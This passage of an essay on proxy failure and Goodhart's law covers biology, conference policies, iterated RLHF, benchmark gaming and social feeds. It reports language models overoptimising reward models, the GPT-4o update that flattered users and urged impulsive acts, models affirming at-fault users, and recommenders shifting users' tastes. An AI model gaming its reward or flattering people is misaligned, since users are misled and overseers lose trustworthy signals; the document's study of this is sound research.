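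Several things can limit the pressure to game a measure. One is a causal link between proxy and goal so close that agents can hardly raise the proxy without advancing the goal. Biologists call signals with such a link index signals, and the Lean kernel's acceptance of a proof is a similar proxy for its validity. It can be hard to tell which signals are this reliable. Many biologists considered red and orange colouring a reliable sign of a male bird's health, because the pigments take resources to obtain or depend on his metabolism. But some male birds have evolved feather structures that make them look more colourful without extra pigment.

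A regulator can also weaken the incentive. Economic models of pay recommend smaller bonuses when employees can easily distort the measure of their performance, which may explain why so many firms pay fixed wages. Competition between regulators helps too. Suppose a sales department rewards staff for the number of calls they make, and they hang up early to fit in more. If revenue falls, managers have a reason to change the measure, and a firm that never changes it may go bankrupt. A public body that doesn't face the threat of bankruptcy can keep a bad measure longer.

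Agents may also care about the goal for its own sake. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) simulates agents who compete on a proxy while the most successful practices spread. This selection alone would eventually leave only practices that serve the proxy, even if nobody set out to cheat. In the simulation, agents who valued the goal could hold this selection back, though competition still limited how far they could pursue the goal.

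### An arms race over a hormone

Offspring are costly to raise, so a mother's body ends some pregnancies early when an embryo shows signs of being unfit. The goal, in the loose sense in which evolution has goals, is healthy offspring, and the proxy is a hormone in the mother's blood. As John and colleagues summarise McCoy and Haig's work, the contest developed roughly like this:

1. Mothers' bodies responded to luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable.
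2. Embryos evolved a hormone of their own, chorionic gonadotropin, which mimics luteinizing hormone. An embryo that produced it was more likely to survive, whether or not it was healthy.
3. The signal was now weaker evidence of health, so selection favoured mothers whose bodies required more of it.
4. Embryos produced still more. Mutations also made the hormone last longer in the blood, which raised its concentration further.

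After several such rounds, embryos produce amounts that one researcher called "heroic", and mothers' bodies require that much. McCoy and Haig found traces of this history in the genomes of primates and horses. Nobody could observe the rounds, so their number and order are a reconstruction.

John and colleagues list three effects of a proxy treadmill. Instability means no balance lasts, because agents keep finding new ways to raise the proxy. Escalation means more of the same proxy, such as more hormone, higher test scores or longer lists of publications. Elaboration means the proxy changes form or regulators add new ones. For example, the hormone's structure changed over time, and schools and universities now also judge students on activities outside class.

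### When a higher bar restores information

Whether raising the threshold helps depends on how the agents increased their output. Suppose a healthy embryo at first makes 10 units of hormone, a weak one makes 6, and the mother's body requires 8.

| Situation | Healthy embryo | Weak embryo | Threshold that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Every embryo triples its output | 30 | 18 | 24 |
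| Any embryo can make 30 | 30 | 30 | None |

If every embryo triples its output, healthy and weak embryos both pass the old threshold of 8, but a threshold of 24 separates them just as well. After this round, the mother has the same information as before, but the healthy embryo has to make three times as much hormone for the same result. If a mutation lets any embryo make 30 units, no threshold works, and the mother's body needs a different sign of health. A proxy can therefore stay useful even when levels rise a lot, provided that high levels remain harder for weak candidates to reach.

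When the number of places is fixed, the standard for winning one rises as competitors improve, without anyone revising it. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and the newborns race to reach one. In one case, 18 newborn Virginia opossums competed for 13 teats. Speed is a reasonable proxy for health, but it also depends on forearm strength, and newborn marsupials have evolved exceptionally strong forearms. An otherwise weak newborn that has put its energy into its forearms can beat a healthier one that has grown evenly, and a harder race would only increase the weaker one's advantage.

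Grades have a ceiling as well. If everyone's grade rises by one step, students who would once have got a B join those who would always have got an A. Employers can't ask for anything better than an A, so they look for other evidence, such as performance in an interview. Stricter marking would restore the lost information, but a university that does this alone puts its students at a disadvantage.

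John and colleagues recount that Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, but no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy. They compare this with a theory about peacocks. A peahen that preferred small tails would have sons with small tails, and other peahens would reject them, so the preference for large tails can persist even if tail size doesn't indicate health. Braganza uses the term *lock-in* for a system that keeps using a proxy even though the people in it widely recognise the proxy's faults.

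### Papers that their authors may not understand

Until recently, a paper that proved a difficult theorem was good evidence that its authors understood the theorem, since they could hardly have proved it otherwise. AI has weakened this link. The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, want to select the best papers and hold a meeting where researchers can learn about new work. They explain in *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such authors might be unable to answer basic questions about their results.

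STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Two related conferences had just seen increases of 50 and 66 per cent, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers for 2027, or many more if they did nothing. They limited each author to five submissions, ended anonymous submission and made all submitted papers public. In early November 2026, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers. The total doubled despite the limit, though nobody knows how many papers there would have been without it. ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose submissions tripled in a year to about 60,000, now limits authors to 20 papers each, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field.

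A limit makes reviewing more manageable and gives authors a reason to submit only their best work, but it doesn't show whether they understand that work. STOC therefore also requires a 20 to 30 minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the paper. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

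This test takes a lot of time. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos would take almost 700 hours to watch, or seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members if only one of them watched each video. Authors also have to prepare and record the talks, but this is less work for those who understand their papers. An author who doesn't understand the proof has to study it first, and so becomes the kind of speaker the organisers want. As with the hormone, the stricter test is informative as long as weak candidates find it harder to pass.

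That may not last. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, notes that AI could generate a video of an author explaining the paper, although this would be prohibitively expensive for now. An author could also read out an AI-written script, though reviewers would probably notice. The videos may also introduce a new error if reviewers judge papers less favourably when the speaker isn't a native English speaker.

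University departments have a similar problem when they hire. They want people who will do good research, and many have used the number of papers as a proxy. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) endorses a statement by a group of theory faculty urging departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also wants departments to test candidates' understanding of these works more thoroughly, for instance by having them explain the work at a blackboard. The cutoff date implies that older papers are better evidence of what a candidate can do.

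Some institutions had already adopted such limits for other reasons. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts describes hiring committees and research funders, many of them in Europe, that judge candidates on a few papers that the candidates choose, so "papers 4 up through infinity do not count". This removes the reward for sheer quantity, but somebody who generates a hundred papers can still submit the three that look best, much as a language model's developers can pick the highest-scoring of a hundred answers. The test of understanding is therefore the more important of the theory group's two proposals.

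Other evidence about candidates is also losing value. Departments can ask candidates how they used AI, but Fortnow expects careful, perhaps misleading answers once those answers affect hiring. Recommendation letters were already hard to interpret, because referees in computer science tend to write the most positive letter they can without lying. Now many letters also seem to be AI-generated.

Only part of the growth in papers is inflation, however. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) observes that AI tools speed up research and improve its results. Work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major conferences. If the goal is new theorems, their number has probably risen along with submissions, though not necessarily by as much. But the same papers have become a worse way to identify people who understand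 their subject.

### Retraining the reward model

Training a language model on a reward model can become a treadmill. Long training on one reward model can eventually make the language model's answers worse, so many developers collect new human judgements of its latest answers, train a new reward model on them and start another round.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) examined whether revising the measure after every round solves the problem or only postpones it. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the goal was a large reward model's score, here from a model with 7 billion parameters. The proxies were much smaller reward models, most with 70 million parameters, and the language model had 410 million. In each of four rounds, the language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model picked the better answer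 in each pair. The researchers trained a new proxy on these choices, then trained the language model on the new proxy.

In the first round, the average score on the goal fell sharply and became negative once the language model had drifted far from its starting point, at a KL divergence of about 200. When the researchers restarted from the original language model each round, the fourth-round score stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between the proxy and the goal narrowed with each round. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version of the method.

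The best results came from training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far, which gave the fourth proxy four times as much data as the first. The extra data can't be the whole explanation, though, because proxies trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than the first one. They had the advantage of learning from the kind of answers that the previous round of training had produced, including some that the previous proxy had overrated. Here, revising the measure added information that the old one lacked, which raising the threshold on the same reward model could not have done.

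Where each round of training began also mattered. Starting again from the original language model was the most reliable method, although it discards whatever the model has genuinely learned. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average score on the goal did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Evolution has no equivalent of starting again, because embryos inherit the mutations that helped earlier embryos raise the signal.

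The experiment was a favourable case for retraining because the large reward model's judgements were correct by definition and new ones were easy to generate. Human judgements are expensive and contain errors that another round of comparisons won't remove. If raters enjoy flattery, a new reward model trained on their choices may just predict that preference more accurately. The models in the experiment were also tiny by current standards, so the number of useful rounds could differ for a large system.

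### Tests that AI systems outgrow

AI researchers compare systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and use each system's score as a proxy for its capability. A benchmark can stop being useful even if nobody games it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, explains that a bad model and a terrible one both score close to 0 per cent, while a good model and an excellent one both score close to 100. A benchmark can therefore distinguish only between models in the middle of its range, and models now pass through the middle quickly.

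The score follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. A standard formula for such a curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (c − d))),

where c is the model's capability, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s determines how steeply the score rises. Suppose s is 1. If a model's capability rises from d to d + 1, its score goes up by 23 percentage points, from 50 to 73 per cent. If it rises from d + 5 to d + 6, the improvement is just as large but the score goes up by only 0.4 points.

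Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores pile up at the top of its scale. Inflated grades pile up in the same way, but a benchmark can saturate because the models really have improved and the test has no room left to show it. A harder benchmark then measures the differences between models that the old one no longer could. However, its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, which makes it hard to follow progress over several years.

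Epoch AI deals with this by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second test is. Researchers can then compare an old model that took only the easy test with a new model that took only the hard one. The index is designed to remain useful after individual benchmarks saturate, but it doesn't prevent companies from preparing their models for the tests.

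A constant supply of new questions doesn't prevent gaming either. On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users ask whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

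Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to find out how much luck could contribute. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a difference of 17 is unsurprising. If chance typically moves a score by 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ, so a company that picks the highest score will often get a better model as well as a lucky score.

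Companies can also train on the questions and votes they collect from the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model improved little on other tasks. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team recommended that the organisers publish every score and limit the number of versions each company can test in private, for example to three at a time. The limit resembles STOC's, but publishing every score goes further because it would stop companies from hiding unlucky results.

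Despite such gaming, much of the rise in benchmark scores appears to be real. If companies had mainly tuned their models to particular tests, a model's score on one test would be a poor guide to its score on another. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks ranked the models identically. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). A company that prepared its models for every well-known test could produce a similar pattern, but this could hardly explain the computer-checked proofs of open problems, because no benchmark contained the answers.

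## What happens when human satisfaction is the target

Voters on Chatbot Arena pick the answer they like better, which gives companies a reason to build models that people like. Thumbs-up buttons, hours spent on a social network and official happiness surveys create similar incentives. In each case the proxy is people's satisfaction, or behaviour that seems to reveal it, and the goal is for people to be better off. Satisfaction differs from rat tails because people get used to what they are given as the optimisation goes on.

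### From ratings to expectations

For a chatbot, the full loop would run like this:

1. Users rate answers, and warm or flattering answers get slightly higher ratings.
2. Training makes such answers more common.
3. Users see more warmth and praise, and their reference point rises.
4. The same warmth now earns lower ratings than it did at first.
5. The developers, seeing approval slip, train the model to be warmer still.

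The loop can also make flattery hard to remove even after it no longer pleases anyone, because users who are used to it would feel its absence as a loss.

Whether the pressure grows from round to round depends on how developers collect feedback. Suppose a user sees two answers side by side, one with a warmth of 80 and the other with 50. The reference point b cancels out, because (80 − b) − (50 − b) is 30 whatever b is. A reward model trained on such comparisons would score the warmer answer higher by the same margin every time. Adaptation adds to the pressure mainly when developers track the ratings of single answers, or how often people come back.

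### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much.

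OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

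A moderate change in the weights of the reward signals can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In an invented example, the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 10. If the thumbs signal has 20 per cent of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.8. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.6 to 6.8.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on its standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

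The A/B test was a poor check because it used much the same proxy as the training. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers, and how much people used the model, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on it. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer, but nobody had trained the model to please them. Campbell trusted Chicago's census more than its vote counts for a similar reason.

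This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for the signals' weights or the size of the change. It also doesn't measure whether anyone ended up worse off. The update lasted only a few days, so it is an example of a proxy failing under optimisation rather than users' standards rising.

OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This weighting should filter out pleasures that wear off quickly, but not harmful advice that people continue to like.

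### Advice that people like

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied that kind of advice. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all of these posts, but eleven leading models still affirmed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of cases on average. An impartial adviser might sometimes disagree with the vote, but would be unlikely to do so half the time. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of problematic actions, including copying a former supervisor's signature onto documents.

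The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The table shows how the sycophantic chatbot changed people's average answers in the third experiment, on scales from 1 to 7.

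| Question | Change |
|---|---|
| How good were the responses? | about +0.5 |
| How likely are you to use this model again? | about +0.6 |
| How far were you in the right? | about +1.0 |
| How willing are you to apologise or put things right? | about −0.5 |

If the quality rating is a proxy for sound judgement, the proxy rose while the goal probably fell. People also trusted the sycophantic model more, and many described it as "objective" or "fair". A friendlier tone did not change the effect on judgement. Telling people that the reply came from an AI system did not change it either, so warning labels are unlikely to help much.

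The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results don't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise. A crowd had already judged the person to be at fault in the imagined conflicts, but there was no such judgement for the real ones, and some people may have been right to think they had nothing to apologise for.

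Cheng and colleagues asked people about their intentions right after the conversation. Willingness to apologise is a second proxy, probably a better one than the quality rating, but nobody checked whether people made up with their friends or were happier months later.

### What people click on and what they ask for

Social networks have optimised for people's reactions for much longer than chatbot companies. In 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for two minutes. The company's experiments had shown that this ranking made people spend more time on the site than a list of the latest posts.

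In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked whether people also wanted the posts the ranking chose for them. In February 2023, the researchers collected the ranking's top ten posts for each of 806 users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. Here engagement is the proxy, and the users' stated preference stands in for the goal.

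Users liked the ranked posts slightly more than the recent ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political posts were much angrier, and the ranking as a whole also favoured hostility towards the other political side. For most posts, engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and for political posts it was misleading.

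Milli and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy of pooling each user's twenty or so posts and picking the ten that the user said they wanted most. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the opposing side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the opposing side stayed about the same. When they broke ties in favour of posts without hostility towards the opposing side, the problem largely disappeared. The experiment is only a rough guide to what a whole platform could do, because it had about twenty posts per user to choose from, and half of those had been picked for engagement.

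A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the ranking with people's values. In the autumn of 2024, 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and a language model labelled the values that posts expressed. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

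Replies may explain this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that clashed with theirs. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, if every other reaction counted as one like, replies would carry about two thirds of the total. Someone who argues with posts they hate would then see more of them.

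Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test. The direct evidence is thin because they analysed only 961 engagement events, of which about 65 would have been replies.

Both audits compare one proxy with another. People's stated wants and values are more considered than their clicks, but they can also be wishful. Neither study followed users to see whether a different feed would have improved their lives. Milli and colleagues cite a trial on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on political hostility for up to three months, so strong reactions to single posts may not lead to lasting harm.

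### Tastes that drift and tastes that return

Audits take people's preferences as given, but a recommender system can change what people like. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues simulated this in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), using several effects from psychology. One is mere exposure, the tendency to come to like what we see often. Each recommendation moves a user's tastes a fixed fraction of the way towards the recommended item. Another effect, hedonic adaptation, moves them a fixed fraction of the way back to a fixed personal baseline.

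Suppose a user's baseline interest in sport is 0, and the system keeps recommending sports videos that sit at 10. Exposure alone would raise her interest to 10. If exposure moves her interest 10 per cent of the way towards 10 at each step, and adaptation pulls it 1 per cent of the way back to 0, her interest settles at about 9.1. If both rates are 10 per cent, it settles at 5. Adaptation therefore limits how far a system can shift somebody's tastes, but stops the shift only if it is far stronger than exposure. In simulations by Curmei and colleagues, adaptation also biased the drift without overwhelming it.

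This kind of adaptation protects the user because the baseline is fixed, whereas in the minimal model the reference point moves. Another simulated effect is closer to that model. Users respond to how far an item beats their expectations, which are an average of their past ratings. When a system always recommended the item with the highest predicted rating, users' interest climbed until their expectations caught up. A small disappointment then set off a downward spiral, until they had lost nearly all interest and the cycle could begin again. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in psychological research, so this part of the model may be wrong.

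They also built a recommender that only offered items in the direction the user's tastes had just moved. It kept users' tastes moving in circles, which produced both higher engagement and a greater variety of items than a standard method that would be optimal if tastes were fixed. A company that added variety as a second measure, to guard against the flaws of measuring engagement alone, would have judged this manipulative system an improvement. The simulations used no data from real users, and they show what could happen under certain assumptions, not how common it is.

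### Liking it less and wanting it more

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured real users' well-being before and after four weeks of conversations with a chatbot. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the chatbot that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

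The researchers created the versions by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern of numbers in the model's internal activity as it produced its answers. Adding the pattern made the model joke, express emotion and talk about itself as a friend might, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The table compares the friendly versions with the formal ones.

| Measure | Difference in favour of the friendly versions |
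|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points |
| How helpful, whole month | None detected |
| Sadness when conversations end, whole month | 6 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship, after the month | 6 points |
| Emotional health, after the month | None detected |
| Social health, after the month | None detected |

The friendly versions' advantage in engagement shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session while the formal versions' ratings rose by 0.19. One would expect this if people adapt to worse experiences as well as better ones. Helpfulness ratings showed no such difference in trend, so people did not simply become bored with answering the questions.

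People therefore came to like the friendly versions less, but they did not want them any less. Their sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the friendlier versions, even though they felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a friendly version instead of a formal one, one more person develops this pattern.

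They read the pattern as an early sign of dependence, but ordinary adaptation could produce part of it. Someone used to a daily chat may no longer enjoy it much but still feel a loss if it stopped, like the employee with her pay rise. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers also let people take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and about 44 per cent did. On average, the friendly versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the formal ones.

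Of the results in this research, those on health come closest to measuring the goal. Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, and the data rule out a benefit or harm of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. These are still self-reports, which could miss a change if people had begun to use the scales differently. A month is also short compared with the ten years over which researchers studied lottery winners.

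The trial randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot, so it is weaker evidence on whether chatting to an AI is better than not doing so. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, but the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random. People who talked about their feelings for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as that group, and those who talked about politics ended up with slightly better emotional health.

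A developer would see an 11-point advantage for the friendly versions in first impressions, but only a 4-point advantage after a month. The later ratings are a better proxy here because the novelty has worn off, and they are closer to the lack of any measured benefit. A developer who instead measured how much people wanted to come back would still see an advantage for the friendly versions long after people had begun to enjoy them less.

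The trial also suggests that ratings would push developers to make models warmer only up to a point. People liked a moderately friendly version best, and the friendliest one less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about half as friendly as the best-liked version, and that models had been getting friendlier every year since 2023. Ratings would therefore still have pushed developers towards more warmth.

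### A national happiness score

Governments can also make satisfaction a target. In *Happiness and public choice*, the economists Frey and Stutzer (2010) accept that surveys measure well-being reasonably well. But they cite Goodhart's law to argue that the average national score would stop being a good proxy for the population's well-being if a government set out to maximise it.

Their evidence comes from other official statistics. Governments have lowered unemployment rates by no longer counting the long-term unemployed. When countries had to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of national income to join the euro, several, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to meet the limit.

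In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, Frey and Gallus (2013) list ways a government could manipulate a happiness survey. It could put the questions in a favourable order, leave out prisoners, or follow up with non-respondents only in prosperous areas. It could also dismiss very unhappy answers as insincere or switch to a different index. Outsiders can check an official unemployment figure against other records, but they cannot check a happiness score this way because only the respondent knows the true answer.

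Small manipulations of the score could matter because real improvement is so slow. Suppose the average score is 7, and a group with an average of 4 makes up 2 per cent of the sample. Leaving this group out raises the score to 7.06. By O'Connor's largest estimate of the effect of economic growth, an extra percentage point of growth would take about six years to raise the score by the same amount.

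Citizens could also distort the score. Frey and Gallus expect supporters of the government to overstate their happiness and opponents to understate it. A single person has almost no influence, since lying by 3 points in a survey of 10,000 people moves the average by 0.0003. But respondents lose nothing by lying, and may do it just to express their opinion. If 45 per cent of respondents added half a point out of loyalty and 35 per cent subtracted half a point in protest, the average would rise by 0.05. Frey and Gallus acknowledge that nobody can predict the direction of the error.

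Supporters of well-being policy reply that governments need some overall aim. The economist Richard Layard, whom Frey and Stutzer quote, argued in 2005 that principles such as freedom give little guidance on how to treat criminals or solve traffic problems, and that only the aim of maximising happiness can settle such questions. In *A Happy Choice*, Frijters, Clark and colleagues base their case on citizens' own evaluations of their lives, out of respect for citizens as political agents. This partly answers Frey and Stutzer's complaint that happiness policy reduces people to "metric stations", because it lets people judge for themselves what makes their lives good. It does less to answer the charge of manipulation, because a ministry can respect people's evaluations and still choose whom to ask.

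The charge applies to any single official target, however, and Frey and Stutzer say they do not want governments to maximise national income instead. They would use happiness research to compare institutions and inform public debate. Frey and Gallus recommend publishing many indicators, because a government would find it hard to manipulate them all at once. Both proposals keep the measurements but reduce the pressure to optimise any one of them. Supporters of well-being policy could accept much of this, as long as well-being still counted when governments chose between policies.

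Frey and Stutzer also imagine a government that raises happiness without falsifying anything, by first lowering people's material aspirations so that they appreciate material benefits more afterwards. In the minimal model, where the reference point closes half the gap to the current living standard each period, a government could let living standards fall from 50 to 30 and wait for people to get used to it. Restoring the old level would then bring felt gains of 20, 10, 5 and so on, about 40 in total, although nobody would be better off than at the start. The earlier fall would have brought felt losses of the same total. A survey taken every period would record both, but a government that needed a good score only in an election year could schedule the losses for earlier years.

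## Where the two patterns match and where they differ

A government that lets living standards fall and then restores them before an election would be using adaptation to game its own happiness score. The two processes can also occur separately. People get used to pay rises that involved no gaming, and Hanoi's rat bounty could fail without anyone adapting to anything. Whether the two processes still follow one pattern depends on what counts as the proxy and the goal.

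### Three ways to match them

| Proxy | Goal | What happens | What one would observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Lasting happiness | The proxy rises, and the goal ends where it started | Happiness fades while income stays constant, after windfalls as well as earned gains |
| Felt happiness | Achievement or biological fitness | The proxy resets and stays informative | Feelings reset after a lasting change, and those whose feelings reset make better choices |
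| Survey answers | Well-being | The goal rises, and the proxy stays flat | Answers stay flat while people rate their past lives lower and other signs of well-being improve |

With income as the proxy and lasting happiness as the goal, the treadmill resembles a weak Goodhart effect, in which raising the proxy further does nothing for the goal. Unlike that effect, the treadmill also erodes gains already made. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak case, selection raised the expected goal from 0.5 to about 0.9, and it stayed there however high the score went. In the minimal model of adaptation, a rise in circumstances from 50 to 80 brings a felt gain of 30, which shrinks towards zero even if circumstances stay at 80.

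One way to tell the two patterns apart is to hold the proxy constant and see whether the goal keeps falling. The American trial of monthly payments came close to doing this, but recipients' circumstances may have slipped back while their satisfaction faded. Another way is to lower the proxy a little. Reducing the required score from 50 to 40 would leave the expected goal at 0.9, but cutting an adapted person's circumstances from 80 to 70 would feel like a loss of 10.

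The causes differ as well. In a reply to commentaries on their paper, John and colleagues distinguish closed proxy failure, in which optimisation itself makes the proxy worse, from open proxy failure, in which the proxy is poor for some other reason. The Hanoi bounty was a closed failure, the only kind their original theory covered. Adaptation to income is an open failure, because the pleasure would also fade for someone who got the money by luck. Relying more on the proxy may help in open failure, but tends to make closed failure worse.

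Chasing income can cause closed failure too. An employee who works every weekend for a higher salary may lose touch with her friends and end up less happy than a colleague who got the same salary without trying. Comparing the two would separate the harm done by chasing the money from the effect of getting used to it.

If felt happiness is the proxy and achievement or fitness is the goal, adaptation counteracts Goodhart's law. Rayo and Becker's forager could distinguish two good routes only after its reference point had moved up. The brain has at least one signal that resets this way. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* describes experiments in which monkeys learned that a cue predicted a reward. Their dopamine neurons came to respond to the cue instead of the reward, and fired less than usual if the reward failed to arrive. A moving reference point would produce this pattern, but the pattern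 doesn't show that resetting improves choices. To show that, researchers would have to compare animals or people whose signals reset at different speeds.

Few people pursue biological fitness, however. In a commentary published with John and colleagues' paper, George Ainslie points out that birth control can increase people's welfare while reducing their number of offspring. A reference point that once promoted fitness may therefore do little for the goals people have now. The reference point also protects the proxy against only one kind of failure. It stops feelings from piling up at the top of their scale, as scores do on an old benchmark, but it doesn't stop anybody from raising the signal directly.

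When survey answers are the proxy and well-being is the goal, the error is reversed, and real gains don't show up in the answers. This is an alternative to the income explanation, since flat answers during decades of economic growth could mean either that happiness did not rise or that people rated it more strictly. The income and fitness explanations can both be true because they concern different goals. For example, the same reset can help someone choose a better job and also keep that job from pleasing her for long.

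### Addiction

Both processes occur together in addiction. John and colleagues describe addiction as proxy failure inside a single brain. The goal is the person's well-being, and the proxy is the signal carried by dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain estimate what things are worth. Possible actions compete for attention and time, and the brain strengthens those that have come with bursts of dopamine. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain overvalues drug-taking without any intent to cheat.

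With an ordinary reward, the error corrects itself because the signal depends on how far the reward exceeds expectations. *Dopaminergic Modulation of Synaptic Plasticity, Its Role in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* describes a learning model by Redish in which a drug adds to this signal. The table shows a simplified version. Each surprise raises the expected value by half the size of the surprise. Food and the drug are both worth 10, but the drug adds 4 to every surprise and keeps it at 4 or more.

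| Occasion | Food: expected value | Food: surprise | Drug: expected value | Drug: surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 12.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 14.5 | 4 |

The expected value of food settles at 10, while that of the drug passes 10 on the third occasion and then rises by 2 with every dose. No real brain could represent an unlimited value, but even a limited rise can lead a person to neglect meals, work and friends. The proxy then rises while the goal falls, which is a strong Goodhart effect.

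Tolerance, the need for larger doses to get the same effect, looks more like the treadmill. According to *The traps of adaptation*, one influential family of theories explains it by a set point in the brain, which corresponds to the reference point b. At first the set point is low, so a small dose produces euphoria and going without has no effect. Repeated use raises the set point until a small dose is no longer enough and abstinence causes withdrawal. In the minimal model with a = 0.5, a user who wants a felt gain of 10 every time needs doses of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. After the fifth dose the reference point is 25, so stopping feels like a loss of 25.

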